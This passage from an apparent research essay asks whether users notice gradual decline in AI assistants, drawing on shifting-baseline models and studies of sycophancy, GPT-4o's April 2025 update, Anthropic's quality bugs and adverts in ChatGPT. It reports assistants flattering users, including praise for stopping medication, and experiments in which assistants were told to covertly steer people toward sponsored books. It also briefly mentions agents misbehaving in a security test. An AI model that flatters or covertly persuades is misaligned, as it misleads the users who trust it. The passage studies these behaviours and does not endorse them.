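Suppose that quality starts at 100 and falls by 2 points a year, that α is 0.2, and that the user notices a problem only when the gap exceeds 15 points. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI assistants, but the value of α is consistent with the weather study. With α at 0.2, the reference eventually trails a steady decline by 1/α, or five years. A baseline that weighted each year from two to eight years back equally would also trail by five years. Since people seem to give more weight to the more recent of those years, 0.2 may be a little low.

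| Year | Quality | Moving reference | Gap from moving reference | Gap from fixed reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 92 | 97.9 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 8 | 84 | 92.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 12 | 76 | 85.3 | 9.3 | 24 |
| 16 | 68 | 77.7 | 9.7 | 32 |
| 20 | 60 | 69.9 | 9.9 | 40 |

The assistant loses 40 points in 20 years, but the gap between it and the user's reference point never passes 10, so the user never notices. Someone who kept comparing the assistant with its original state would notice the decline in year 8. Whether the user notices depends on how fast the assistant declines relative to how fast the user adjusts. With these values, any steady decline of less than 3 points a year would go unnoticed however long it lasted.

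If quality instead drops by 20 points at once and then stays level, the gap is 20 and the user notices immediately. The gap shrinks to 16 after a year and 12.8 after two, which is below the threshold, so the user has less than two years to object. Moore and colleagues have a similar concern about climate policy, which tends to advance during short periods of public attention. An assistant can change in either way, because a company can replace the model overnight or alter it slightly with each version.

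The sudden fall also better describes replacement, in which an assistant takes over from something better. Suppose a flattering assistant replaces a writer's demanding editor, so that the quality of feedback falls in a single step. The writer would find the praise absurd at first but, if the illustrative numbers are right, would more or less accept it after two years. The schoolgirl never has even that short period of surprise. However, the model leaves out that a writer who still hears from a human editor now and then has a reason not to adjust.

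### Newcomers and veterans

Suppose a newcomer starts using the slowly declining assistant in year 10, when its quality is 80, and takes 80 as normal. The newcomer's gap is zero, while a veteran who has used the assistant since year 0 has a gap of 8.9. Five years later, the newcomer's gap is 6.7 and the veteran's is 9.6. Most of the veteran's advantage has gone, and neither has noticed a problem.

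The result changes if people adjust more slowly. In the next table, the decline stays at 2 points a year and the threshold stays at 15. Only α changes.

| Yearly adjustment (α) | Veteran's gap in year 15 | Newcomer's gap in year 15 | Veteran notices | Newcomer notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed reference) | 30 | 10 | Year 8 | Year 18 |
| 0.05 | 21.5 | 9.0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 | Year 14 | Year 24 |
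| 0.2 | 9.6 | 6.7 | Never | Never |

The worry about a generation raised with AI makes sense if people adjust slowly, because the veteran then notices the change ten years before the newcomer. But if people adjust quickly, nobody notices, and growing up with AI makes little difference. The weather study suggests that people adjust quickly. If they also do so with assistants, nearly everyone is at risk of missing a slow change in how the assistants behave.

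This seems to conflict with the ecological studies, in which older people often knew more about past losses. Both findings can be true if people can remember an old state without using it as their standard. A fisher may accurately describe the catches of 1960 and still judge this morning's catch against the last few seasons. The reference point b in the model is the standard people react against, which may differ from what they can recall.

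The model also simplifies by treating quality as a single number that users perceive without error, whereas real replies vary in quality. When the gap is close to 10, a reply only 6 points worse than average would cross the threshold. Users would therefore notice individual bad replies and could complain about them often, without realising that the average had been falling for years.

### Gradual and abrupt misconduct

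According to the model, a gradual decline should meet less resistance than an abrupt one of the same size. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported what looked like direct evidence for this. In the study, 76 people saw pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid better, with a small risk of a $5 penalty.

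For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same estimates for the last six rounds. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. In a second experiment, participants then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a jump, so the gradual rise appeared to have changed what people believed as well as what they approved.

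This evidence is now weak. In a statement dated February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from, Bazerman wrote, "I have lost faith in the paper's claims." He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original result. One failed replication doesn't prove that people spot gradual misconduct as easily as abrupt misconduct. But the most intuitive part of the argument, that people accept step by step what they would reject all at once, now lacks a reliable experiment of this kind to support it.

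### When bad cases become rarer or more common

There is better evidence that people judge each case against the cases they have recently seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the dots came from the blue end of the range at first, but for some students that share then fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

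The same thing happened with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people playing the part of an ethics committee rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

This result suggests the opposite of the worry about AI, because users would become stricter as assistants misbehaved less often. They could then believe that assistants were as unreliable as ever, even though the assistants had improved.

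The model can accommodate this, because a reference point that follows recent experience will rise when experience improves. It also implies the reverse, which Levari and colleagues tested too. In their fifth study, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and participants became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. The argument about AI requires the same shift with flattering replies, so that users stop counting the milder cases as flattery becomes common. However, the study had only 22 participants, and the team did not repeat this test with faces or research proposals.

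In one of the other studies, participants' judgments shifted even though they had been told that blue dots would definitely become rarer. In another, the shift still occurred when participants were asked to be consistent and the five most consistent were offered $10, although the statistical results suggest that the money weakened the effect. Reading about shifting baselines may therefore not protect someone from them.

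Levari and colleagues also compared a gradual fall in the number of blue dots with an abrupt one and found no difference in the result. This fits the model, in which people end up with the same reference point whether the change is gradual or sudden. In the model, gradual change gives people less chance to notice it while it is happening, but the experiment did not measure that. The gradual fall was also quick, so the share of blue dots differed between the two groups in only 150 of the 800 trials and was 6% in both for the last 450.

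### The effect of finding out who was right

The participants in these experiments never learned whether their answers were correct. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback. Fifty-one people recruited online did both versions, and in each the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, they became more willing to call a dot blue, as in the earlier experiments. With feedback, they became less willing to do so and missed more of the blue dots.

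The second pattern is well known from research on visual search. In a simulated baggage check, people missed considerably more guns and knives when the share of bags with weapons fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people respond to whatever they can keep track of. Without feedback, they notice that they are saying "yes" less often and try to compensate. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying it.

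In both versions d′ hardly changed, while c moved in opposite directions. This is some of the clearest evidence that experience can change people's thresholds while leaving their ability to tell cases apart intact. To calculate d′ and c, the researchers needed a correct answer for every dot, which they supplied by splitting the colour range in half. Levari and colleagues had declined to calculate either measure for their own data because, they argued, there is no objectively correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue. Researchers studying borderline flattery will have the same problem.

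People who use assistants get very different amounts of feedback. A programmer who runs tests after every change soon finds out whether the assistant's code works, while someone who asks for personal advice may never find out whether it was any good. These results suggest that the programmer could get worse at catching an assistant's failures as they became rarer, even though each one might matter more. If failures became more common, feedback might usefully make the programmer stricter, but Lyu and colleagues did not test an increase in failures.

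In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had first worked with feedback kept their cautious standard after it stopped, at least for a short time, and the widening effect did not appear. Early experience therefore shaped later judgement, as the claim about AI-native people requires, but "early" here means the first 600 shapes of an online task. Judging dots and shapes that appear for half a second is very different from talking with an assistant for years, so the experiments are best read as evidence about the mechanism.

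### Slow change in full view

People can underestimate a slow change even when they can see the whole record. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) describes experiments with 799 people that compared two ways of presenting the same trend. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, the idea came partly from Princeton, New Jersey, where the local lake had not frozen over for several years and residents missed the skating. The loss was a clear sign of climate change to people who might otherwise have overlooked its gradual effects.

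The researchers showed each participant a chart for a fictional town, either of its winter temperatures or of whether its lake had frozen each year. The two sets of data had equally strong trends. On average, people who saw the lake chart rated the effect of climate change on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26–0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 66% of the people who saw the lake chart gave a higher rating than the average person who saw the temperature chart. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures.

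Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested a reason. People who saw yes/no data were more likely to see a sudden shift in the pattern, and they agreed more about when it came. The researchers call this an illusion because the underlying change was gradual. In terms of the model, yes/no data make a slow decline look like a sudden fall, which people are much better at noticing.

Participants saw the full history on a screen, so the experiments can't show how people react to changes they live through. They do show that a record is not enough if it presents the change as a gentle slope. The same should apply to a chart of an assistant's average quality over ten versions. A yes/no record of whether each version pointed out the main flaw in a bad essay might get more attention.

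### Normalization of deviance

Organisations usually keep records, but their standards can still drift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage after an early flight. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the flights continued. Later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return made that amount seem normal too. Vaughan's main point is that this could happen without anyone being reckless or breaking the rules, because each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before.

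Here the reference point moved within an organisation, but the shuttle engineers remembered the original design and saw the damage, which they documented flight by flight. They came to accept more of it. Staff turnover did not cause this change, because the standard moved within a few years among people who had been there throughout.

Vaughan's account is a detailed history of a single case, so it can't show how often this happens. Research on misconduct in organisations describes similar processes, in which a questionable practice becomes routine and people stop seeing anything wrong with it. But Gino and Bazerman pointed out that the work they reviewed gave no empirical evidence that these processes occur. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* does describe four experiments by Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, who found that getting away with minor infractions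 made it easier for people to justify more serious ones. The people in these experiments were justifying their own conduct, so their position is closer to that of a company judging its own product than to that of a user judging someone else's.

An AI company that accepted slightly more flattery in each new model could go wrong the same way the shuttle programme did, even with years of test results on file. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected because unusually cold weather was forecast and they feared the seals would fail. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the evidence. By then the shuttle had flown safely with damaged seals several times, and the engineers could not prove that this flight would be different.

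## Recorded changes in AI assistants and who noticed them

The shuttle engineers had a record of the damage after every flight, but nobody has kept a similar record of how candid AI assistants are. This makes it hard to test the argument's first premise, that assistants slowly get worse in some respect. Their ability to solve problems has risen steeply since 2022, so any decline must be in something else, such as candor, willingness to disagree or independence from advertisers. Most available measurements concern sycophancy, and most documented cases are sudden changes that users disliked.

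### Sycophancy from one model to the next

Researchers have known since 2023 that assistants can change without notice. That year, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found large changes on several tasks. Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that they also measured how often a version gave different answers to the same question (2.8% and 7.0%). Most later studies omit this check, which is needed to tell a small change from ordinary variation. The 2023 study can't show a trend, however, because it compared only two versions, three months apart.

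The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report the longest series in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, two for each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money. The user leaned towards a different option in each of the two messages. An AI judge then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each model's first reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the share of supporting arguments shows no statistically significant trend among models released since 2024 (a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77).

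This is the best evidence on the worry about slow decline, but it counts against that worry and fits the one about replacement much better. All of these models were sycophantic, so the schoolgirl whose assistant praises all her homework would have had a sycophantic one whichever year she started.

However, the series covers only models that were still available in 2026, and only their first replies to questions about decisions, so it can't show whether a model becomes more flattering over a long conversation. It also orders models by release date rather than following one product as its users experienced it. No long series seems to do that for any major assistant.

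Shorter comparisons show sycophancy going up and down rather than steadily getting worse. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave eight versions of Google's Gemini 350 prompts designed to draw out flattery or agreement, and scored the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). Without added instructions to be honest, the average rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. The least sycophantic model in generation 3.0 was back to about the level of 2.0 Flash. The exact figures deserve little weight, because one of the tested Gemini models assigned the scores, and the five people who checked a sample of them included Keough and family members.

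OpenAI's models seem to have improved between GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested both in ChatGPT. Another AI system played a user with delusions or conspiracy theories, and research assistants copied the messages across and graded each reply. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn. They also tested the models through the API, the interface programmers use, where GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as in ChatGPT. Conlon and Schwardmann's series relies on APIs, so it may not describe what ordinary users see.

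A lower sycophancy score isn't always an improvement, because a company could achieve it by making an assistant more stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position that the user endorsed with how often they adopted one that a reliable source endorsed. Anthropic's Opus 5 followed the user much less often than its Sonnet 5 did (21% of cases against 78%), but it also followed the reliable source much less often (27% against 98%).

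Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that a constant level of flattery may do less harm than a rising one. In their experiment with 1,500 people, talking to an ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A chatbot instructed to flatter more had no clear effect in either direction. The researchers propose that people expect some flattery and discount it, so it misleads them mainly when it exceeds what they are used to. If so, getting used to flattery could protect people, but only if they know that the assistant flatters. A child who takes the praise at face value would not discount it.

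### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented change in an assistant's candour lasted less than a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not actively announce it.
- Over the weekend, staff watched how people used the model and what they reported. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation.
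- On Monday 28 April, they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

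Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

Those testers were experienced designers who knew earlier models well. They also knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Both kinds of knowledge gave them an advantage, and neither depends on remembering life before assistants.

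People outside the company used similar comparisons. According to Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that the Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt and compared it with the one in use after the withdrawal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ordinary users who compared ChatGPT's replies with those of earlier releases, or with Claude, Gemini, books and web searches. Others pretended to be a different person and asked again. A teenager could do any of these things if the earlier version or an honest rival assistant was available.

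Users in the A/B test liked the new version, but the reaction to the full release was so bad that OpenAI withdrew it within days. One possible reason is that a thumbs-up records a reaction to a single reply, and compliments that please someone at first may become irritating when repeated. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who had whole conversations, rated the more flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But that chatbot was more sycophantic than any of the 102 models in the comparison, so people may like flattery up to about the level that companies already provide.

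Users also seem to have objected more to the increase in flattery than to its level. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and when Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o that October, it was clearly more sycophantic than GPT-5. OpenAI may have changed it again in between. But if the restored version was similar to the one they tested, users rejected a sudden rise in flattery within days and then used a rather flattering assistant for months with much less protest. This is what one would expect if they judged each version against the previous one.

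### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

Three bugs made Anthropic's assistant Claude worse in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers on 5 August. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the routing error much more common, and on 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, more than three weeks after the routing error began. The first fixes came on 2 September.

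A rough calculation shows why the problem drew so little attention in the early weeks. Suppose users flag 80% of bad replies and 20% of good ones, like the first user in the earlier table on sensitivity and thresholds. If no replies are bad, they flag about 200 in every 1,000. If 0.8% are bad, they flag about 205, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. If 16% are bad, they flag 296. Many of the misrouted replies were probably fine, so the real increase would have been smaller.

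Users' reports also contradicted each other. After one request went to the wrong server, a person's follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some people had a run of bad replies while others had none. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Someone who asked a colleague whether Claude had got worse could easily have heard that it hadn't.

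In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the faults, Willison quotes the company's explanation of why its own tests did not help much: "The evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the tests missed them, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices to customers, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

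Much the same thing happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default, to make replies faster | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's record of its earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

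Users again complained before Anthropic could reproduce the problems. Anthropic had tested the instruction about short replies for several weeks and found no drop in performance, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Users soon noticed the change in default reasoning. They could have switched back, and Anthropic added notices about this option, but most kept the lower setting.

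These cases show that people can notice a loss of quality that a company's tests miss. But programmers get much quicker feedback than the girl with the overpraised essay. The faults also affected Claude's competence more than its candour, and appeared within days or weeks.

### When users wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured the reaction in a collection of 668,000 Reddit posts. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points after the release, the worst result for any OpenAI model. Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1.

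GPT-5 was the less sycophantic of the two models by Kirgis and colleagues' measure. Users had noticed a large change immediately, but the version they opposed was better in this respect. In a similar case from the ecological research, people used to an unnaturally dense forest were less willing to have it thinned.

People missed more than the flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of posts under the hashtag #Keep4o, found that many users had built their work around how GPT-4o behaved and lost the benefit of that effort without warning. Others wrote as if someone had taken away a trusted colleague. In a larger collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that 15% were mainly about people's experiences with the model. A slightly larger share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

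Users were also poor at saying what had changed. Many complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran three OpenAI models through the same 14 emotional conversations and scored the replies out of 10:

| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

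The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remembered its best moments. A person in crisis could not be expected to notice that the assistant had missed the crisis.

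This is only a partial test of the complaint. An automated judge did all the scoring, using a tool that belongs to Michael Keeman's company. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5, the model many protesters were complaining about. But the result suggests that users' complaints are better evidence that something changed than of what changed.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that feedback from the model's admirers had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now also adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. Because people's attachment to an old model can influence new ones, a newcomer who has never used GPT-4o may start with an assistant that has some of its manner.

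By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. This small figure is weak evidence that nearly everyone had got used to the change within six months, though some probably had. Many users couldn't choose GPT-4o because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers, and its successors had become more like it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 also left ChatGPT on 11 March, although programmers can still reach some old models through the API.

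Over longer periods, complaints don't track quality well enough to replace measurements. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, although the models became much more capable. The share of negative posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. People's expectations probably rose too, and the people posting may have changed.

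### Advertising

Advertising is the clearest recent change that might affect whose interests a chatbot serves. According to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026), OpenAI introduced adverts to ChatGPT's Free and Go plans a few days before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The change was sudden and visible to people already using those plans. Children who start on a free plan now will have no memory of ChatGPT without adverts, so in this respect their starting point differs from that of earlier users.

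An assistant can show adverts without giving worse advice, but the serious risk is that its recommendations come to favour companies that pay, perhaps by a little more each year. No one seems to have published a comparison of ChatGPT's recommendations before and after the adverts arrived, so there is no evidence yet that this has happened, and little to rule it out. Researchers who want to find out later will need answers from before February 2026, and will have to rely on whatever conversations people happened to save.

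### Gradual changes, and changes nobody reported

Changes that nobody notices don't get recorded. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts because users had complained, and users complained because the changes were abrupt and unwelcome. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but only the April update has a detailed public history. The well-known cases would therefore be mostly sudden changes even if gradual ones were more common. A gradual change that users enjoy, such as a slow increase in praise, matters most for people raised with AI and is the least likely to produce complaints.

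Researchers have come across a few quieter changes by repeating their own tests:

- Kirgis and colleagues compared results for GPT-5 from August and October 2025, obtained through the API under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed.
- *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an identical test of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026. It attributes this to a silent update, but the comparison rests on eight runs each time.
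- *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found changes in a Claude model that Anthropic describes as fixed. One part of its bias towards answering yes or no halved while another stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

None of these discoveries began with a public outcry. They show that unreported changes happen, but not how often or whether most are for the worse. The change in GPT-5, for example, was a large improvement.

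There is less evidence of gradual change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots the same questions over 25 days in autumn 2026. After the first day, their ratings of presidential actions drifted by a further 0.06 to 0.14 points on average, generally less than the difference between one chatbot and another. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) studied companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Over four weeks, the chatbots probed less in conversations with vulnerable users, and changes in what the users talked about did not explain the decline. This pattern is more worrying and is the closest match to premise 1, but a month is too short to show whether the decline would continue.

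A gradual change can also stay hidden until something else reveals it. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, raising the share of harmful advice in steps. When the model reasoned before answering, it looked no worse than a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share rose. Kaplan caused this change deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often companies' models drift. But a user of such a model could see nothing wrong for months, then see the whole change at once when the company shortened the model's reasoning to save money.

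Some misbehaviour never reaches users. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a security test in July 2026, and no ordinary user could have seen it. The independent evaluator METR reconstructed the misconduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

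## What adults notice in AI assistants today

The users who rejected the flattering ChatGPT of April 2025 could compare it with the version they had used the week before, but a person being steered by an assistant within a single conversation has no such comparison to make. If adults who grew up without assistants rarely notice this steering, that upbringing can't be protecting them much, and people raised with AI would be at little disadvantage.

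### A sales pitch in a chat window

The best test so far is Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which asked 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records, so sponsored books were on average neither better nor worse than the rest. Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

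One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. In the first of these four groups, the assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the second, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third group faced the same persuasion but also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels. In the fourth, the assistant had instructions to persuade people and to hide what it was doing.

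Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy among those who noticed | Detection accuracy overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
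| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Most people who missed the assistant's attempts to promote sponsored books never suspected anything. Those who did suspect it could usually tell which books it was promoting. Compared with the neutral chat, persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and the share noticing bias by 12, so it changed about three choices for every person it made suspicious. When the assistant concealed its persuasion, it was less persuasive, but almost as few people noticed anything as in the neutral chat.

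The warning and labels helped less than one might expect. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to how the assistant was arguing. Some participants may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the 35.1% figure is too low. But that can't explain why more than half still picked a sponsored book. The difference from the group without labels was not statistically significant.

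The assistant's methods help explain why so few people noticed. It praised the sponsored books, but how it treated the other books better predicted its success. It added caveats to them or gave them a flat sentence that offered no reason to read them. The link with success is a correlation, because the assistant chose its own tactics in each conversation. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. To recognise this as steering, a customer would need to know how an impartial assistant would have described the same five books, and nobody of any generation has a memory of that.

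Participants didn't much regret their choices either. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, 38% of the persuaded group and 33% of the search group kept the book. That difference could easily be due to chance. After learning which books were sponsored, only about 5% of the persuaded group, on balance, switched to the money. The steering may have done most of them very little harm, and people might be more careful when choosing a pension.

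Nearly all of these people grew up without AI assistants. Only 6% were under 25, and anyone aged 25 or over in early 2026 was at least 21 when ChatGPT appeared. Three-quarters used an assistant at least a few times a week. This large group of adults still noticed very little. Salvi and colleagues don't report detection rates by age or AI use, so their results can't show whether younger or more frequent users did worse.

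The experiment also made noticing harder than it would be at home, because the researchers asked participants not to check the assistant's claims by looking the books up elsewhere. The results therefore describe what people can notice from the conversation alone, in one session of about ten minutes.

### Wrong answers are easier to catch

Adults do better when an assistant makes a mistake about something they know. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 adults, mostly from Germany, Switzerland and the UK, read 15 short exchanges in which a chatbot gave medical advice. Five of the answers were inaccurate. Between 42% and 77% of participants rejected each of these, and the one about heartburn was rejected most often. When the inaccurate answer was about a headache with disturbed vision, 36% thought it was accurate.

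Both experiments include good and bad cases, so they allow a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c). In the medical advice experiment, a false alarm is rejecting an accurate answer, and in the book experiment, it is reporting bias in the neutral chat.

| What people faced | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate medical advice | 58% | 14% | 1.30 | 0.45 |
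| Persuasion with warning and labels | 40% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Persuasion | 22% | 11% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Concealed persuasion | 15% | 11% | 0.19 | 1.15 |

These values pool everyone's answers. The false alarms for the books were also partly correct, because the neutral chat did show sponsored books first. The medical participants had an easier task, because the researchers asked them to judge each answer's accuracy as they read it, whereas the book buyers who saw no warning heard about possible bias only afterwards. Even so, real adults shopping for a book were about as bad at detecting ordinary persuasion as the worst-off imaginary user in the earlier table, and their threshold was even higher. That user had a d′ of 0.5 and a c of 0.8, to represent someone who had lost skill and become more tolerant.

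Age made no significant difference to how much people trusted the medical advice, and neither did having asked a chatbot for medical advice before. This evidence is limited because Denecke and Gabarron tested whether older people trusted all the advice more or less, which is closer to a question about threshold. They did not test whether older people were better at telling accurate from inaccurate advice. The survey was also small, and the researchers decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician check them.

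### Manipulation that passes for ordinary help

Some kinds of manipulation are much easier to recognise than others. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people about "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. Each person read 11 pairs of chatbot replies to the same message. Only one reply in each pair contained a manipulative pattern, which was based on a real incident. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

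| Pattern | People who recognised it (of 34) |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Favouring particular brands | 31 |
| Pretending to have professional authority | 29 |
| Padding a reply to prolong the conversation | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 |
| Using sources without disclosing them | 15 |

Here, 31 of 34 people recognised commercial promotion, compared with fewer than a quarter of the book buyers. It was probably easier to recognise here because participants saw an honest reply beside the manipulative one and were asked a question that gave them reason to be suspicious. The promotion was also out of place, since the user in the scenario asks what colour of light helps with sleep and the assistant adds a list of lamps with prices. The book buyers had asked for recommendations, so they had no reason to be suspicious when they got one.

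Shi and colleagues found that people overlooked manipulation when it resembled what they expected from a chatbot. They mistook padding for thoroughness and compliments for good manners. In one scenario, half the participants missed the flattery even with a plainer reply next to it. In another, an assistant congratulated a user for stopping their medication, and one participant called the reply "heart-warming". Others paid attention only to whether the assistant had answered the question. After reading a reply in which the assistant guessed that the user had a very high IQ, a participant with little knowledge of AI said, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right".

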